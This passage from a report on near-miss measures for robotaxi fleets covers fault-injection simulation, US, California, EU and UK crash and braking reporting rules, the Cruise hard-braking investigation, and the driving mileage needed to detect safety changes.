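Even the reconstruction is uncertain. According to NHTSA's notice, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference could affect when she first came into view, and perhaps how much caution the scene called for. As of September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and the board had not determined a probable cause.

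An operator could simulate a child running out from behind each stopped vehicle that its cars pass near schools, and track the average impact speed. This would measure the cars' caution directly, on streets where a near-miss count may stay at zero for months.

### Simulating what the car fails to see

Replaying conflicts from a car's own log misses objects that the car never detected, as does counting conflicts in that log. The replay check by Yan and colleagues, which finds the moment when a crash became unavoidable, assumes that perception is perfect. The choice of tests can leave out other faults. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a Waymo programme that covers conflicts started by other road users, which excludes those the car starts itself, such as by driving into a closed lane or past a school bus.

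Fault injection addresses this by corrupting what the simulated car perceives. Some tools disturb the camera or lidar data. Others alter the list of objects the perception software outputs, which is simpler and works for any sensor. Nascimento and colleagues took the second approach in the junction simulations described earlier, where the fall in closest distance was a poor guide to the rise in collisions.

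The study's design probably understates how dangerous the faults are. In runs with a permanent fault, a single random draw at the start determined whether the fault would occur at all, with a probability between 1% and 50%. If the team divided those runs evenly among its five probabilities, the car perceived everything correctly in about four out of five. Intermittent faults could be just as mild. At the 1% setting, a vehicle would vanish for 15 milliseconds about every second and a half, which would hardly affect the car's driving. The published fivefold rise in the odds of a collision from a missed vehicle is an average that includes many such runs.

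The delay fault shows how a near-miss measure can be wrong even when the car detects everything. The longer delay was about 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle crossing at 15 m/s travels 8.7 m. Suppose the self-driving car crosses ahead of that vehicle with a true PET of 1 second. In the car's delayed record, the other vehicle arrives 0.58 seconds late, so the recorded PET is nearly 1.6 seconds. An analyst using a threshold of 1.5 seconds would not count this as a near miss. A useful follow-up to the junction study would calculate TTC and PET from both the simulator's true positions and the corrupted ones, and compare how well the two versions track collisions.

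Fault injection can estimate how many close passes a given fault produces for each crash, a ratio that can't be estimated for software from data on human drivers. It can't show how often the fault occurs on real roads, because the researchers choose its frequency. If a roadside camera or a second set of sensors then counted the real close passes in which a car failed to respond, an operator could use the ratio to estimate how many crashes that fault will cause. The estimate would cover only the faults that had been simulated.

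## Reporting rules and the design of a fleet monitor

An operator that sees its own near misses rising can fix the cause without telling anyone. Regulators and outside researchers depend mostly on what companies have to report, which in the United States is mainly crashes. The federal Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation, but not near misses. A revision in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report the minor ones described earlier, in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi and does little damage.

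### What authorities collect

California went further on 28 April 2026. Until then, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report disengagements, the occasions when the software or a safety driver switched off automated driving. New rules replaced these with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A company's reports depend on its permits, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists:

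| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a person to take over |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Under the testing rules the California DMV adopted, a braking event counts if the software slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The road must also have a posted limit of 35 mph or more.

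California's DMV treats carrying passengers for a fee as deployment, so Waymo doesn't have to file braking reports for its paid rides. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* does require a company to include its braking events from the previous 12 months in its first deployment application. A company that already has a permit and wants to operate in a new area must first drive 25,000 test miles. It must file braking reports for those miles, but not once the service opens.

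The San Francisco County Transportation Authority objected in *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that nobody could assess safety consistently if companies reported braking during testing but not during deployment. It also objected that the draft didn't require deployed fleets to report mileage. The DMV later added the mileage requirement but still didn't require deployed fleets to report braking.

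Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a car in a deployed self-driving fleet appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Rule violations were the clearest warning in the school-bus and closed-lane cases, so these notices may be more useful than braking reports, although they cover only what an officer sees.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report crashes and other safety-relevant occurrences, including emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision. But the regulation sets no threshold for deceleration or time-to-collision, so two manufacturers could report very different numbers of occurrences for the same driving. UN guidelines for assessing automated driving also call for monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service.

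In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform on the road. TRL, formerly the government's Transport Research Laboratory, has proposed using leading indicators for this but concedes that their link to risk is unproven.

### Why California asks about braking

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* defends the braking reports with studies of human drivers and the experience of insurers, who have found that drivers who brake hard more often also have more crashes. It cites a 2021 analysis of the SHRP2 recordings by Mao and colleagues, which found that a threshold of 0.47 g (4.6 m/s²) best identified problem drivers. It also quotes a study that treats hard braking as a sign that the driver reacted too late. That interpretation is reasonable for human drivers, but software may brake hard because it reacted promptly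 to something that wasn't there.

The first draft of California's hard-braking rule covered braking beyond 0.5 g that slowed the car by 7 mph in one second, on any public road. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department narrowed the rule because companies might otherwise report many harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public. It added the 35 mph speed-limit threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The threshold makes sense for rear-end crashes, but it excludes many of the streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica was on a street with a 25 mph limit, so its braking would not have been reportable under the rule even during testing.

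The DMV cites a federal investigation of Cruise only as a reason to collect reports of immobilised vehicles, although the investigation also covered hard braking and seems an obvious motive for the braking rule. NHTSA opened the investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars had braked hard with a human supervisor on board (Axios' *Why GM's self-driving robotaxis are facing a federal probe*, 2022). Those crashes injured two people, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In October 2023 NHTSA asked about two more crashes in which Cruise cars had braked with no obstacle ahead (The Fiji Times' *US auto safety agency investigating two new GM Cruise crash reports*).

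The agency eventually found 7,632 hard-braking events, according to *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation*, but that number means little without the mileage and the braking threshold. At the rate in Google's study for local roads in California, human drivers would produce that many in about 250,000 miles, though Google's threshold was only 3 m/s².

GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) quotes Cruise describing a fault in which vehicles following too closely could make the car's sensors less precise, and the car could also react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. In August 2024 Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis, though it disagreed that a recall was necessary.

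NHTSA then closed the investigation, partly because Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after its software updates, as reported in ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. The agency used a count of non-crash events to judge whether a repair had worked. Hard braking was an unusually good measure of this fault because the braking itself was the danger. But Cruise supplied the data, and it had stopped driverless operations in October 2023, so its cars may have been driving in different conditions after the updates. The count also came late, since crashes had prompted the investigation 20 months before the recall.

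### What the braking reports leave out

The reports contain more than a count. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed. An analyst can use the last two to calculate TTC and DRAC for a vehicle ahead. In both of these examples, the car brakes at 6 m/s² when it is 20 m from a slower vehicle:

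| Closing speed | TTC | DRAC | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4 s | 0.6 m/s² | Braked far harder than necessary |
| 15 m/s | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² | Narrowly avoided a collision |

These two events would look the same in a bare count. Companies can also enter "no recognized object" as the trigger, which helps identify phantom braking. If the DMV publishes these details along with the totals, they will address much of the concern that people will mistake sensible braking for dangerous driving.

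However, the template has no column for the software version. The DMV can ask for the version when it looks into an incident, but nobody can compare releases using the monthly reports alone. The template also has no column for the vehicle behind, which mattered in the Cruise fault.

The mileage reports also cover different roads from the braking reports. Companies report each test car's total miles, but they have to report braking events only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a month, half of them on such roads, and has ten reportable events. If it moves to routes where 80% of the miles are on such roads, we should expect 16 events, even if the fleet drives just as safely. The San Francisco authority had asked for mileage by place, road type and time of day, which would largely solve this problem.

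The most serious gap concerns objects that the software doesn't detect. If a test car fails to detect a pedestrian, the safety driver has to brake, but the rule covers only braking by the software. Disengagement reports used to cover these takeovers. The DMV's first draft would have kept those reports and required companies to include a takeover even if their simulations showed that no crash would have followed.

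After industry objections, the department stopped requiring disengagement reports because many disengagements were routine and of little use for judging safety. The system-failure reports that replaced them cover a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the software from driving reliably. A company might reasonably decide that failing to detect one pedestrian doesn't qualify, and California would then receive no report of the encounter.

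The DMV was right that a total of all disengagements is a poor safety measure, but some takeovers contained the evidence a near-miss monitor needs. A better rule would require companies to replay each takeover without the safety driver's action, then report those that would have ended in a crash or passed a stated near-miss threshold. Companies would also have to keep the recordings so that others could check the replays.

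### How much driving it takes to notice a change

Suppose a monitor should notice when the rate of some event doubles. It should do so at least 80% of the time, and when nothing has changed it should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This takes about ten expected events at the normal rate. If the monitor raises an alarm at 16 or more events, the Poisson distribution gives

$$\Pr(X \geq 16 \mid \text{10 expected}) \approx 0.049$$

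$$\Pr(X \geq 16 \mid \text{20 expected}) \approx 0.84$$

The necessary mileage is therefore ten divided by the normal rate. The first two rates below are Waymo's, the other two are invented, and the smaller fleet drives 100,000 miles a week:

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week | Smaller fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 900 million | More than 4 years | More than 170 years |
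| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 15 million | Less than 4 weeks | Nearly 3 years |
| Severe near miss | 10 | 1 million | Less than 2 days | 10 weeks |
| Milder near miss | 100 | 100,000 | About 4 hours | 1 week |

Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the mileage needed to detect a doubling in injury crashes. Tracking near misses would reveal a fleet-wide change of that size only a few weeks sooner for Waymo, but years sooner for a small operator.

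Smaller changes take much more driving. If the rate rises by a factor of $r$, the expected number of events needed is roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{2(\sqrt{r} - 1)}\right)^2$$

Detecting a 50% rise takes about 31 events, and detecting a 20% rise takes about 170. Waymo would need about 250 million miles, or more than a year of driving, to record 170 injury crashes. It would record 170 severe near misses in 17 million miles, or about a month. Near misses can therefore help even the largest fleet detect modest changes.

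Near-miss measures can also help an operator evaluate new software. Suppose an operator driving 4 million miles a week puts a release on 5% of its cars, which together drive 200,000 miles a week. Detecting a doubling in injury crashes among those cars would take about 75 weeks, compared with five weeks for a doubling in severe near misses. Within 75 weeks the operator would normally have installed the release on the rest of the fleet or replaced it, so it would need to use near misses to decide whether to expand the release.

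Monitoring is harder in new cities. California requires 25,000 test miles before a company expands, and a near miss would have to happen once every 2,500 miles for ten to be expected in that distance. A first deployment requires 50,000 test miles, in which a company with Waymo's injury rate would expect 0.03 injury crashes. The San Francisco authority calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would finish those 50,000 miles in 20 days, and asked for at least 1 million miles instead. A million miles would be enough to notice a doubling in the severe near misses in the table.

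All of these figures apply only when the normal rate is already known. Estimating that rate from an equally short period roughly doubles the number of events needed in each period. A new city also has its own normal rate, because its streets and traffic are different.

Frequent checks add false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one measure checked every week on new data would raise two or three false alarms a year, and 20 measures would raise about one a week. Engineers might soon ignore them. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of events required from ten to about 23. That increase is manageable for near misses, but it would more than double the wait for injury crashes.

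The calculation also assumes that events are independent, which Waymo's closed-lane entries were not. A monitor needs separate counts for the main types of conflict, because a combined count could miss a dangerous fault that affects only one kind of encounter, as the school-bus case showed.

### Testing the monitor against later crashes

Quick detection is of little use if near misses don't track crashes. An operator could test whether they do by comparing software releases, but it should first register the test publicly, as medical researchers register trials. The registration would specify the near-miss measure, its formula and threshold, how road users are assumed to move, and which roads are included. It would also state how the operator expects each type of crash to change and what result would count as a failure.

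Otherwise it is easy to choose a favourable definition afterwards, such as whichever threshold made Waymo look better in the study of cut-ins.

For routine updates, the operator could install the new release on a random half of its cars in each city and keep the old one on the rest for the same weeks. Both groups would then face the same weather, school holidays and roadworks. Without random assignment, a rise in near misses could just mean that schools had reopened. The operator shouldn't delay a fix for a known danger to run this test.

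Independent observers would check the operator's count using cameras at a sample of junctions. Suppose the cameras record 50 close passes involving the fleet, and the cars' logs contain 45 of them. The logs miss 10%, which matters little if that share stays constant. If a new software release raises the share to 30%, the operator's near-miss count could fall while the cars drive worse. The observers have to use the same registered definition as the operator, and some cameras should be at crossings with many pedestrians, where a missed detection is most dangerous.

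The last step is to compare near misses with later crashes. The operator could count near misses during the first 5 million miles of each release and crashes during the next 45 million. This would test whether near misses are a leading indicator of crashes, which Google's study of hard braking did not test.

At Waymo's rate, 45 million miles would produce about 30 injury crashes, with random variation of about 18%. The difference between two releases would vary by about 26% through chance alone. If the true injury rate typically changes by 20% from one release to the next (an invented figure), even a perfect near-miss measure would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the observed changes:

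$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.26^2}} \approx 0.6$$

Reliably distinguishing that correlation from zero would take about 18 releases, or more than four years at one release a quarter.

Using crashes of every severity would be much quicker. At the earlier rate of 648 crashes in 116 million miles, each release would have about 250 crashes, and a perfect measure could reach a correlation of about 0.9. Six or seven releases might be enough. A sensible plan would start with all crashes, sorted by type, and repeat the test on injury crashes as they accumulate. Several operators could pool their results if they used the same definitions and analysed each fleet separately first. Even then, serious injuries would probably remain too rare for a convincing test.

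The registration should require the operator to publicly report every release that reduces near misses but increases crashes. These releases matter most, and a good average correlation between near misses and crashes can hide them. The operator should also check whether releases with similar near-miss rates have similar crash rates, as Prentice's condition would require.

### Gaming, access and industry's objections

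A fixed braking threshold gives companies an incentive to limit how hard their cars brake. A company could avoid nearly all braking reports, and make its record look better, by capping braking at 4.9 m/s², just below California's threshold. From 15 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 19 m. A car braking at 4.9 m/s² would still be going about 6.4 m/s (14 mph) at that point. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

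One remedy is to report how much braking the situation required. An event in which a car needed to brake at 5.6 m/s² to avoid a collision would then count even if the car braked more gently. This measure is harder to manipulate, though it still depends on what the car detects and measures.

Developers can also train software on a published measure, as some already do in simulation. An auditor could guard against this by filing a second measure with the regulator and keeping it secret until the results are in. If the published measure improved while the secret one got worse, engineers would have reason to check the recordings.

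Auditors would need those recordings. California requires companies to keep, for three years, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but its braking rule has no such requirement. Without one, the data could be gone before anyone had a reason to check it.

Companies may also redact confidential business information from what they send the DMV, if they justify it. The San Francisco authority argued that companies had abused confidentiality claims in California, and wanted the DMV to publish all the data it received. Publishing raw recordings would go too far, because they show people in the street as well as how the software behaves. Auditors could review the recordings under confidentiality rules. Counts by software release, city and road speed, with matching mileage, would reveal far less and should be public.

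Companies also objected to the manual review needed to explain the cause of each braking event in writing, so the California DMV dropped that requirement. The concession was reasonable because software can fill in most of the remaining fields and the DMV can still ask about particular incidents.

SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, raised a more fundamental objection, saying it was difficult to assess the safety benefits of the new reports. It also said companies had too little time to build the necessary systems. The DMV extended some deadlines, but it has no evidence that hard braking by software predicts crashes.

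The history of disengagement reports partly supports this objection. California created them in 2014 and had concluded by 2026 that they offered no meaningful insight into safety. It could also collect braking reports for years without learning much about safety, unless someone tests whether they predict crashes. California could set the braking-report requirement to expire and renew it only if the reports pass that test.

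The test can't rely only on the fleets that file braking reports, because they drive too few miles. Companies testing in California logged 4.2 million driverless miles in a year, which would produce about three injury crashes at Waymo's injury-crash rate. The DMV would need braking reports from deployed fleets as well.
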